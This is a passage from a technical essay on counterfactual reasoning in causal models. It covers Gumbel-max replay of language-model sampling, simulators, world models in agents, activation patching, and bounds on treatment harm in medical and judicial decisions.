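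Sampler 2 could easily arise by accident. Suppose a sampler lists the tokens from most to least probable and picks the first one at which the running total of probabilities exceeds $U$. If "yes" has a probability of 0.501 on the first prompt and 0.499 on the second, "yes" comes first in the first list and "no" comes first in the second. Using the same $U$ for both prompts then always gives opposite answers, although the probabilities are almost the same.

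The source code shows which sampler a system uses, so replay gives a definite counterfactual answer for that system. But a company could replace sampler 1 with sampler 2 without changing how often any user sees any answer, and a penalty based on whether the answer would have been different would jump from zero to its maximum. It is hard to say what harm such a penalty would prevent, which favours the view that experiments are enough.

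### Gumbel-max counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) shows that the problem remains even when every transition probability in an environment is known. In the paper's example, an action has four possible outcomes, and outcome 2 occurs.

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under the action taken | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
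| Probability under the alternative | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Suppose the mechanism divides the line from 0 to 1 into four intervals with these lengths and returns the outcome whose interval contains $U$. Since outcome 2 occurred, $U$ lies between 0.25 and 0.5. The alternative would have led to outcome 3 if the intervals run in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, and to outcome 4 if they run in the order 1, 2, 4, 3.

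Oberst and Sontag find the first answer unreasonable, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. They propose a condition called *counterfactual stability*. If outcome $i$ occurred, the alternative could have led to outcome $j$ only if

$$\frac{p'_j}{p_j} > \frac{p'_i}{p_i},$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the probabilities under the action taken and the alternative. Here the ratio is 1 for outcome 2, about 0.83 for outcome 3 and 2.5 for outcome 4, so only a change to outcome 4 is possible. When there are two actions and two outcomes, stability implies that nobody's outcome changes against the average effect, and this is enough to settle the counterfactual. In the yes/no example it selects sampler 1.

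The *Gumbel-max* mechanism satisfies the condition. It draws a separate noise term $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$ for each outcome, with each $u_j$ uniform between 0 and 1, and returns

$$\arg\max_j\,\{\log p_j + g_j\}.$$

This reproduces the probabilities $p_j$ exactly. To find a counterfactual, the programmer keeps the noise terms and replaces $p_j$ with $p'_j$. In the four-outcome example, outcome 2 would have occurred again with probability 10/13, or about 77 per cent, and outcome 4 otherwise. Stability allows both this answer and one in which outcome 4 would have occurred with probability 1, so the condition alone doesn't determine the counterfactual when there are more than two outcomes.

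Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data cannot distinguish Gumbel-max from any other mechanism with the same probabilities. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) argue for choosing Gumbel-max. They assume that each option has a fixed score plus independent noise from one common distribution, and that the option with the highest total is chosen, as in Louis Thurstone's 1927 model of human choice. With more than two options, the noise must then follow the Gumbel distribution to match a language model's probabilities. They defend this assumption mainly by its long use in research on decisions, which is not evidence about how chance works in a hospital or a market.

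### Replaying a language model

Chatzi and colleagues asked Llama 3 8B-Instruct for a fantasy story about a captain, whom it named Lyra. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new random numbers, the story soon diverged from the original. When they reused the original random numbers, it matched for a while but ended with the captain reunited with a lost love instead of mourning a vanished treasure. Across 4,000 one-token changes to the model's answers, reusing the random numbers consistently kept the text closer to the original than drawing new ones did. But the text regenerated with reused numbers moved further from the original under interval sampling than under Gumbel-max, even though the token probabilities were the same. The measured effect of changing one token therefore depends partly on the sampler.

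They also had the model invent census records, then regenerated each one with the same random numbers but the person's sex changed. Most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen had they been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen had they been men, although men and women had the same median income in the original records. Given enough samples, fresh random numbers would produce the same average change in income, but the share of people whose income changes depends on how the sampler uses its random numbers.

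If nobody stored the noise, Ravfogel and colleagues sample it from the values that would have produced the observed text. They used this method to study an edit that makes the model GPT2-XL place the Louvre in Rome. In one sentence, the museum's date changed from 1308 to 1108, and the person credited changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. The edit also changed roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the text in unrelated sentences based on Wikipedia. Gumbel-max replay changes a sentence only if the edit changed the model's probabilities, so these changes prove that the edit had side effects, but the percentage depends on the choice of mechanism. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses recovered noise to control how closely a rewritten piece of student work follows the original, which doesn't require the counterfactual to be correct.

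*Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) compares language models by giving them the same random numbers. On benchmarks, this leads to the same conclusions as independent sampling with up to 75 per cent fewer samples. But when a judge model picks the better of two responses, each model's win rate can differ from its rate under independent sampling. Koch and Imai's additivity test explains why the two cases differ, since a gap between average scores is a sum of one term for each model, while a win depends on both responses at once.

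### Simulated patients and users

Replaying a run with the same random seed is most useful when the agent's real environment is itself a program, such as a game or a software sandbox. Nobody can rerun a market or a patient's treatment with the same random factors. A simulator of people is a structural causal model that somebody has written or fitted to data, and that model can be wrong.

A simulator may predict the wrong averages. Oberst and Sontag simulated patients with sepsis and recorded 1,000 of them under a good treatment policy. They then hid the patients' glucose levels and diabetes status, fitted a model to the remaining data, and used it to train a new policy. The new policy scored higher than the original under standard evaluation methods but did much worse in the full simulator. Gumbel-max replay gave equally optimistic results. It implied that about 10 per cent of the patients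 had died but would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such record, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. Although the replay's answer was false, it was useful for choosing which records a doctor should read. A trial of the new policy would also have exposed the error, but it would have harmed patients.

A simulator can also predict every average correctly and still be wrong about individuals, and no trial would expose the error. In the recommender simulation that Farquhar and colleagues used, users become more interested in whatever they see because that rule is written into the program. The program can therefore calculate exactly what each simulated user would have preferred under random recommendations. Another programmer could write a simulation with the same averages in which different users change, and data from a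 real platform might fit both equally well. If a language model simulates the users, reusing the random seed repeats the noise in the model's sampling, not the randomness in real users' behavior. Chatzi and colleagues warn that counterfactuals generated this way may not agree with how people understand cause and effect.

### Assumptions that settle every counterfactual

*Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) shows that identifying all of a model's counterfactuals does not require recovering the noise itself. Two models are *exogenously isomorphic* if relabelling the noise behind each variable, one for one, turns one model into the other, with the probabilities and mechanisms otherwise unchanged. Such models agree on every counterfactual. Replacing $U$ with $1-U$ throughout sampler 1 is a relabelling of this kind. Sampler 2 makes the replacement for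 only one of the two prompts, so it is a different model.

One sufficient assumption is that each variable always rises with its own noise, whatever values its causes take. Suppose users stay between 0 and 10 minutes under the default posts and between 0 and 20 under the new ones, with every length in each range equally likely. If length of stay rises with the noise in both cases, users keep their rank, so someone who stayed 7 minutes under the default posts would have stayed 14 under the new ones. If it falls with the noise under the new posts, a trial would give the same results, but the ranks would reverse and the same person would have stayed 6 minutes.

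With this assumption, independent noise and a known causal order, observational data determine every counterfactual. Chen and Du build the assumption into neural networks, so networks that fit the data perfectly also give the same counterfactual answers. That agreement doesn't show that users keep their rank. In both models A and B, each noise value gives a different opinion for a fixed feed, and only the requirement that opinion always rises with the noise rules out model B.

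### What an agent's world model contains

A designer might hope to extract the missing quantity from a capable agent that has already worked it out. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that an agent able to pursue a wide range of goals must have a predictive model of its environment, which an observer can recover from its choices. Suppose a push opens a sticky door 70 per cent of the time. The observer gives the agent a goal it can meet in two ways: press a left button and then open the door on at most $k$ of 10 pushes, or press a right button and then open it on more than $k$. The chance of at most 6 successes is 35 per cent and of at most 7 is 62 per cent, so a competent agent switches from right to left when $k$ rises from 6 to 7. The observer can infer from this switch alone that the probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74, and can narrow the range by using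 more pushes.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that cannot fully observe their environment. Agents are rarely equally good at every goal, so *World Models in Pieces* (2026) looks for guarantees about individual transitions.

The recovered probabilities are interventional because they describe what follows each action. As with control incentives, environments that differ only in their cross-world probabilities reward the same policies, so an observer cannot tell from the agent's choices which environment the agent is in. The observer recovers a table of transition probabilities like the one from which Oberst and Sontag derived conflicting counterfactuals.

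Even interventional predictions can fail outside the agent's training environment. Bellot and colleagues describe a medical AI that knows exactly how two treatments affect blood pressure and recovery. A hospital then uses it for patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two world models fit everything the AI has learned but predict different recovery rates for these patients:

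| | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First world model | 20% | 80% |
| Second world model | 80% | 40% |

An observer who doesn't know which model guides the AI cannot predict which treatment it will choose. An experiment would help here, because an AI that had also learned from patients on the second drug would necessarily have learned the right row. Bellot and colleagues prove that evidence from several environments can narrow the range of possible choices. But if the AI learns only that some mechanism has changed, not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

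They also ask whether an observer can tell if an AI believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. If members of the first group have an average utility of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's behaviour is consistent with a belief that belonging to the second would have changed this by any amount from −0.6 to +0.4. But with two groups and no other recorded characteristics, the AI's knowledge of an experiment that sets group membership would settle the answer by the same arithmetic as the two-feed trial. An experimenter can sometimes set membership by changing the name on an application, but usually cannot change the person's actual group.

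### Counterfactual claims about a network's insides

Researchers can intervene inside a neural network through *activation patching*, in which they replace some of the network's internal values, called activations, during a run and see how the output changes. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that this provides only interventional evidence. If a patch makes a model refuse harmful requests more often, it shows that changing those activations affects refusals on the tested prompts. A counterfactual claim would be that a particular change would have made the model refuse one specific prompt with which a user got past its safeguards. In the paper's pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence for them.

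Patching an activation in a language model may not always give the true counterfactual, but it seems to in one case. Once the prompt and weights are fixed, a standard network computes its token probabilities without any randomness, which enters only when the sampler picks a token. Rerunning the network on that prompt with one activation changed therefore shows exactly what the probabilities would have been under that change. Cross-world quantities, which compare outcomes with and without a change, are easier to obtain here than anywhere else in this field because there is no hidden noise to match between the two runs.

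The researcher must still specify what stays fixed. Joshi and colleagues make this point about claims that a component was necessary for some behaviour. Suppose a model refuses if either component $S$ or a backup $T$ is active, and $T$ switches on only when $S$ is off. On one prompt, $S$ is active, $T$ is off, and the model refuses. If the researcher turns $S$ off and lets $T$ respond, the model still refuses. If the researcher turns $S$ off but holds $T$ at its original value, the model complies. Both results are correct, and the second is a nested potential response of the kind that defines a control incentive.

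Claims about concepts are harder to test. To find out whether a model would have refused if it had recognised a request as dangerous, a researcher has to know which activations represent that recognition. Several edits to the activations may produce a refusal, and each may also change other things. Rerunning the model with the same seed shows exactly what each edit does, but not which edit corresponds to the concept.

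## Bounds, assumptions or abandonment: acting on what no experiment measures

Outside a simulator, a designer who wants an agent to avoid harm usually has to act without knowing how much harm each action does. The designer can have the agent work with the range of values that the data allow, assume whatever is missing, choose an objective that doesn't need the missing quantity, or stop treating counterfactual harm as a reason to prefer one action over another. Most of the debate over these options is about medicine, where researchers have disagreed for years about whether doctors should care about outcomes that nobody can observe.

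### The range that two survival rates allow

In Richens and colleagues' example, 50 per cent of patients survive untreated and 80 per cent survive with either treatment. Let $h$ be the share who would survive untreated but die if treated. All of them are among the 20 per cent who die when treated, so $h$ is at most 20 per cent. It could also be zero, because everyone who would survive untreated might survive treatment too. In general, if a share $q$ survive without treatment and a share $p$ survive with it,

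$$\max\{0,\ q-p\} \le h \le \min\{q,\ 1-p\}.$$

The share who live only because of the treatment is $h + p - q$, which here lies between 30 and 50 per cent. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, derive the same limits but argue against using them. They show that the range shrinks to a single value only if the outcome of at least one option is certain.

These limits are most useful when bad outcomes are rare. If 99.5 per cent of patients survive a treatment, it cannot kill more than 0.5 per cent of them, whatever would have happened without it. A designer can therefore cap harm by keeping bad outcomes rare, and can check their rate with an ordinary trial. When bad outcomes are common, the limits are much less informative. They are the same for Richens and colleagues' two treatments, although one harms nobody and the other kills 10 per cent of patients.

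### Narrowing the range with ordinary records

In 2000, Tian and Pearl showed that records of patients who chose their own treatment can narrow the range. Maringgele and Etesami give their formula for the share who benefit, and subtracting $p - q$ turns it into limits on harm. Let $s$ be the survival rate among patients who choose for themselves, and let $m$ be the share who either take the treatment and die or refuse it and survive. Then

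$$\max\{0,\ q-p,\ s-p,\ q-s\} \le h \le \min\{q,\ 1-p,\ m,\ 1-m-(p-q)\}.$$

The limit $m$ holds because anyone the treatment would kill either takes it and dies or refuses it and survives. The limit $s-p$ holds because a patient who survives when free to choose, but would die if treated, must have refused a treatment that would have killed them.

Suppose three hospitals each run a trial and find survival rates of 50 and 80 per cent. In ordinary care, half of each hospital's patients choose the treatment.

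| Hospital | Survive after choosing treatment | Survive after refusing it | Share whom treatment would harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | exactly 20% |
| B | 100% | 80% | 10–20% |
| C | 60% | 100% | 0% |

Half the patients at hospital A choose treatment, and all of them survive. If everyone were treated, overall survival would be 80 per cent, so only 60 per cent of those who refuse would survive treatment. Since they all survive without it, treatment would kill 40 per cent of them, or 20 per cent of all patients.

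Mueller and Pearl used a comparison of this kind in 2023 to argue that good decisions need counterfactual analysis. In their example, as Koch and Imai describe it, a treatment has the same average effect on men and women but is safe for women and harmful for men, a difference in safety that a trial alone would not reveal.

The calculation assumes that the trial and the records cover the same population, and that patients in ordinary care get the treatment they want. Dawid and Senn think such conditions almost never hold.

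Designers with a limited budget can also work out in advance which experiments would narrow the range most. In an example from Maringgele and Etesami, records alone leave a range 0.6 wide, and a trial of either option would narrow it to 0.5 or less. Finding the best set of experiments is computationally hard in general. But when they looked for the best single experiment in test networks, checks based on the causal graph ruled out between 50 and 88 per cent of the candidates on average.

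### What a cautious agent does with a range

Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the upper limit when the exact harm is unknown. With their harm-penalised utility, treatment scores $0.8 - \lambda h$ and no treatment scores 0.5, where $\lambda$ is the agent's aversion to harm. If the agent assumes $h$ is 0.2, it treats only when $\lambda$ is below 1.5.

Another rule minimises the largest possible *regret*, which is the gap between the agent's score and the best score it could have achieved had it known $h$. If the agent withholds treatment, its largest regret is 0.3, which occurs when $h$ is 0. If it treats, its largest regret is $0.2\lambda - 0.3$, which occurs when $h$ is 0.2. It therefore treats when $\lambda$ is below 3. In *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud note that this rule departs from classical decision theory, which maximises expected utility.

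When $\lambda$ is 2, the first agent withholds even the treatment that harms nobody, and 30 more patients in every hundred die. The second agent treats, but has no reason to prefer the harmless treatment to the one that kills 10 per cent, because the range is the same for both. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, by Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, adds that such bounds may yield no recommendation, especially when there are many options.

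### Monotonicity

Assumptions can narrow the range further. Maringgele and Etesami treat an assumption much like an experiment, as something that burdens the analyst and affects the width of the range.

The most common assumption is *monotonicity*: the options can be ordered so that moving up never makes anyone's outcome worse. Each person is then fully described by the lowest option that works for them, if any. Suppose that in a trial 50 per cent of patients survive untreated, 65 per cent on a low dose and 80 per cent on a high dose. Under monotonicity, 50 per cent survive whatever they receive, 15 per cent need at least the low dose, 15 per cent need the high dose, and 20 per cent die regardless. The trial therefore determines how the three outcomes vary together.

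Monotonicity can be a reasonable assumption when people know how an intervention works. But it sets $h$, the harm of treatment, to zero, so it cannot be used to measure that harm. A trial with survival rates of 50 and 80 per cent cannot rule out monotonicity, but ordinary records sometimes can. Hospital A's records show that treatment would kill a fifth of patients, so a designer who plans to assume monotonicity should check such records first.

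### A copula with an unknown correlation

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026) instead assumes a *copula*, a function that combines the separate distributions of two outcomes into a joint distribution. Let $r$ and $\sigma$ be the average and standard deviation of the outcome under the chosen action, and $r'$ and $\sigma'$ those under a reference action. If both outcomes are normally distributed and a Gaussian copula joins them, the share of people harmed is

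$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{r' - r}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 - 2\rho\sigma\sigma'}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two actions. Experiments can measure everything in the formula except $\rho$. The paper recommends trying a range of values for $\rho$ to see whether the conclusions change.

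They can change a great deal. Suppose an action raises the average outcome by 1 and the standard deviation is 2 under both actions.

| Assumed correlation $\rho$ | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share harmed | 40% | 36% | 31% | 13% | 0% |

Even this table understates the uncertainty, because it covers only Gaussian copulas. Under other joint distributions with the same two normal curves, almost 80 per cent of people could be harmed, if most lose a little and a minority gain a lot.

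The training method subtracts $\beta$ times the estimated harm rate from each recorded outcome, then applies a standard reinforcement learning algorithm to the adjusted data. In simulations with 1,000 people and 20 time steps, the resulting policy caused the least harm of the four compared and had the second-best outcomes. The paper also proves a limit on how far the learned policy's harm can differ from that of the best policy. The proof relies on the estimated harm rate approaching the true one as data accumulate, which in practice requires the right copula and $\rho$.

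A larger test used records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible treatments. A policy trained to ignore harm had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of 0.268. The table gives the harm rate of the harm-averse policy, with its average outcome in brackets.

| Penalty $\beta$ | $\rho = 0$ | $\rho = 0.5$ | $\rho = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.122 (5.32) | 0.126 (5.32) | 0.130 (5.70) |
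| 5 | 0.081 (5.11) | 0.109 (5.09) | 0.113 (5.25) |
| 7 | 0.065 (5.10) | 0.065 (4.90) | 0.077 (5.07) |

The penalty cut the harm rate by at least half in every case and lowered the average outcome by between 6 and 19 per cent. With $\beta$ at 5, changing $\rho$ from 0 to 1 raised the harm rate by about 40 per cent.

These figures are weak evidence that $\rho$ matters little. For all three values of $\rho$, the paper reports the same harm rate, 0.268, for the policy that ignores harm, although the formula would normally give a fixed policy a different rate at each value. The comparison may therefore show how $\rho$ affects what the algorithm learns, but not how much the estimated harm of any one policy depends on $\rho$.

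### Choosing a loss that a trial can measure

A designer can avoid both ranges and untestable assumptions by choosing an additive loss, in which each term depends on the outcome under only one action. Koch and Imai give numbers for the judge who can release, supervise or detain an arrestee. A crime adds 1 to the loss, supervision adds 0.03, and detention adds 0.3 but prevents all crime. In their population, 40 per cent of arrestees would commit no crime if released, and 45 per cent would commit none under supervision.

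Suppose the judge regrets unnecessary restrictions. Detaining someone adds 0.4 to the loss for each more lenient option under which that person would have committed no crime. Supervising someone who would have committed no crime if released adds 0.04. This loss is additive.

A fuller version, which is not additive, adds a penalty of 1 if the judge releases someone who would commit a crime only if released, or supervises someone who would commit one only under supervision. In Koch and Imai's population, 20 per cent of arrestees would commit a crime only under supervision. The last column describes a population with the same trial results but no such people.

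| Option | Ordinary loss | With regret | With regret and penalty, 20% | With regret and penalty, 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.850 | 0.650 |
| Supervise | 0.580 | **0.596** | 0.796 | **0.596** |
| Detain | **0.300** | 0.640 | **0.640** | 0.640 |

The additive loss includes the judge's concern about needless detention, and that concern changes the best option from detention to supervision. The loss omits any concern about whether the judge's choice caused the crime. If the judge adds that concern, the best option is detention in one population and supervision in the other, and no experiment can distinguish the two populations.

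For a doctor who only decides whether to treat, this approach has no advantage over an ordinary loss function. An ordinary loss function can weight deaths after treatment more heavily than deaths without it, but it cannot single out the deaths that treatment caused.

### Deciding without counterfactuals

Dawid and Senn would drop the counterfactual question. They argue that a doctor needs to know only the likely outcome of each option, given what the doctor knows about the patient. If 49 per cent of similar patients recover with treatment and 21 per cent without it, the doctor should treat them all. No other rule based on the same information would lead to more recoveries. A method that gives extra weight to harm, and so sometimes recommends the option with the lower recovery rate, will therefore lead to fewer recoveries, which they find hard to call ethical.

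They also argue that guessing at unobserved outcomes gains nothing. If a study recorded a blood marker that nobody has measured in the present patient, the doctor could consider each possible value and average the results, but that would just give the overall recovery rate. Dawid and Senn regard a patient's pair of potential outcomes as another unmeasured marker. Richens and colleagues' own equation for benefit and harm implies that $h$ makes no difference to the decision when every recovery counts equally.

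Their deeper objection is that the pair of outcomes may not exist. We can meaningfully say what would have happened to this patient under the other option only if the patient's state and the laws of physics already determined it. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) traces the dispute between Dawid and Pearl to the same issue. Pearl holds that adding unobserved variables can make any probabilistic causal model deterministic, and Dawid denies that doing so is always meaningful. The paper concludes that at least one of Dawid's claims holds even by Pearl's own standards. This weakens the reply that accepting a structural causal model means accepting its counterfactuals, because Dawid need not accept the model.

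Sarvet and Stensrud start from medical ethics instead. They define *interventionist harm* as giving a patient a treatment whose expected utility, among patients with the same relevant features, is lower than that of no treatment. They argue that this is closer to what doctors mean by "do no harm". When two treatments do equally well in trials, either counts as proper care, even if some patients would die on one and live on the other. They also question why harm should carry extra weight. Withholding treatment from a patient whom it would kill saves one life, and so does treating a patient whom it would cure. The two choices differ only if treating counts as acting and withholding does not.

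Mueller and Pearl replied that an approach based only on experiments can miss a harmful treatment, as in their example of men and women. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) answers that their comparison is unfair, because it uses the records of patients' own choices in the counterfactual analysis but not in the experiment-only one. At hospital A, a doctor could ask patients whether they want the treatment. Those who would refuse it survive 100 per cent of the time without it and 60 per cent with it, so the doctor should leave them untreated, a decision that requires only these two averages and not $h$.

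The rejoinder proves that, under Mueller and Pearl's minimal assumptions, the two approaches always agree on whether a treatment is harmful. The lower limits on $h$ help explain why. If treatment raises survival overall, records can prove that it harms someone only if $s - p$ or $q - s$ is positive. A positive $s - p$ means that treatment lowers average survival among those who would refuse it, and a positive $q - s$ means that it does so among those who would choose it. Comparing average survival within each group therefore reveals the same harm.

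This is a strong answer to the claim that only counterfactual analysis can detect harm. It does not help someone who wants to avoid harm hidden within groups that benefit on average, as in Richens and colleagues' example. Mueller and Pearl's method does not help either, because the records may not narrow the range at all.

### Axioms for counterfactual preferences

Another criticism is that counterfactual preferences are incoherent. Gelman and Mikhaeil argued this in 2025 with a game of Russian roulette, which Koch, Imai and Strzalecki discuss. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. The player's utility is 1 for choosing the first gun when only the first would have spared them, and 1/2 for choosing the second when only the second would have. If the two outcomes are independent, the expected utility is $5/6 \times 1/7 = 5/42$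 for the first gun and $1/2 \times 6/7 \times 1/6 = 3/42$ for the second, so the player picks the more dangerous gun.

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki reply that the utility is foolish for this game but could suit another decision. Suppose 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would under cash bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents rearrest for about 14 per cent of them and causes it for about 12 per cent. A judge who thinks the state should be especially careful not to cause harm might reasonably prefer release.

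To show that such preferences are coherent, they use the axioms that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed in 1944 for choices under uncertainty.

- *Completeness*: the decision-maker can compare any two prospects.
- *Transitivity*: if the first prospect is at least as good as the second, and the second as the third, then the first is at least as good as the third.
- *Independence*: mixing two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, does not reverse a preference between them.
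- *Continuity*: small enough changes in probability do not reverse a strict preference.

A prospect is normally a probability distribution over what actually happens. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki instead define it over the decision and the outcomes under every option, chosen or not. They prove that preferences satisfy the four axioms on this larger space if and only if they maximise the expected value of some counterfactual utility. The violations that critics found arise from describing the same preferences using realised outcomes alone.

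Two further axioms separate the positions in this dispute, and a harm penalty violates both. Under the first, the decision-maker is indifferent to what would have happened under the other options, and the utility reduces to an ordinary one, as Dawid and Senn recommend. Under the second, the decision-maker cares about those outcomes but not about how they vary together, so the utility is additive and a trial can measure its expected value.

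There is also evidence that people's choices depend on what they might have had. Most people prefer \$3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of \$4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of \$4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of \$3,000. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so no ordinary utility function based on money alone can produce both choices. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki show that a utility function that includes regret can produce both. This describes how people choose, but does not show that an agent should choose the same way.

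The axioms show that someone can penalise harm without contradicting themselves, but they don't supply the missing probabilities. In the roulette game, the preference for the more dangerous gun depends on the two guns' outcomes being independent. If everyone who would survive the more dangerous gun would also survive the safer one, choosing the more dangerous gun can never save anyone, and the same utility favours the safer gun.

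Gelman and Mikhaeil propose to avoid this by applying the utility to the survival probabilities themselves. Choosing the second gun then scores 1/2, because it offers the better chance of survival, and choosing the first scores 0. But Koch, Imai and Strzalecki point out that a utility can be extended from outcomes to probabilities in several ways. Writing the original utility as a product, for instance, makes the first gun the better choice again.

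### Which disagreements data could settle

Even if everyone accepted the harm figures for Richens and colleagues' two treatments, Dawid and Senn's rule would still rank the treatments equally, and Richens and colleagues would still prefer the harmless one. No further data could resolve this disagreement, because it is about whether a death the doctor causes is ethically worse than one the doctor fails to prevent.

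Now suppose two designers agree on the ethics and both set $\lambda$ to 2, but one assumes that $h$ is 0 and the other that it is 0.2. The first scores treatment at 0.8 and the second at 0.4, compared with 0.5 for no treatment, so their agents make opposite choices. This disagreement is statistical, and records of patients' choices or a test for the allergy might settle it, but a larger trial of the same kind would not. Dawid would add that $h$ may have no true value.

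An agent's choices don't always show whether a disagreement is about values or beliefs. An agent with $\lambda = 2$ that believes $h$ is 0.1 scores treatment at 0.6, and so does an agent with $\lambda = 1$ that believes $h$ is 0.2. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki note that, within a single population, many combinations of values and beliefs can explain the same ranking of policies. To let others judge the ethics and the statistics separately, a designer who uses a harm penalty would have to publish both the weight on harm and the assumption used to estimate harm.
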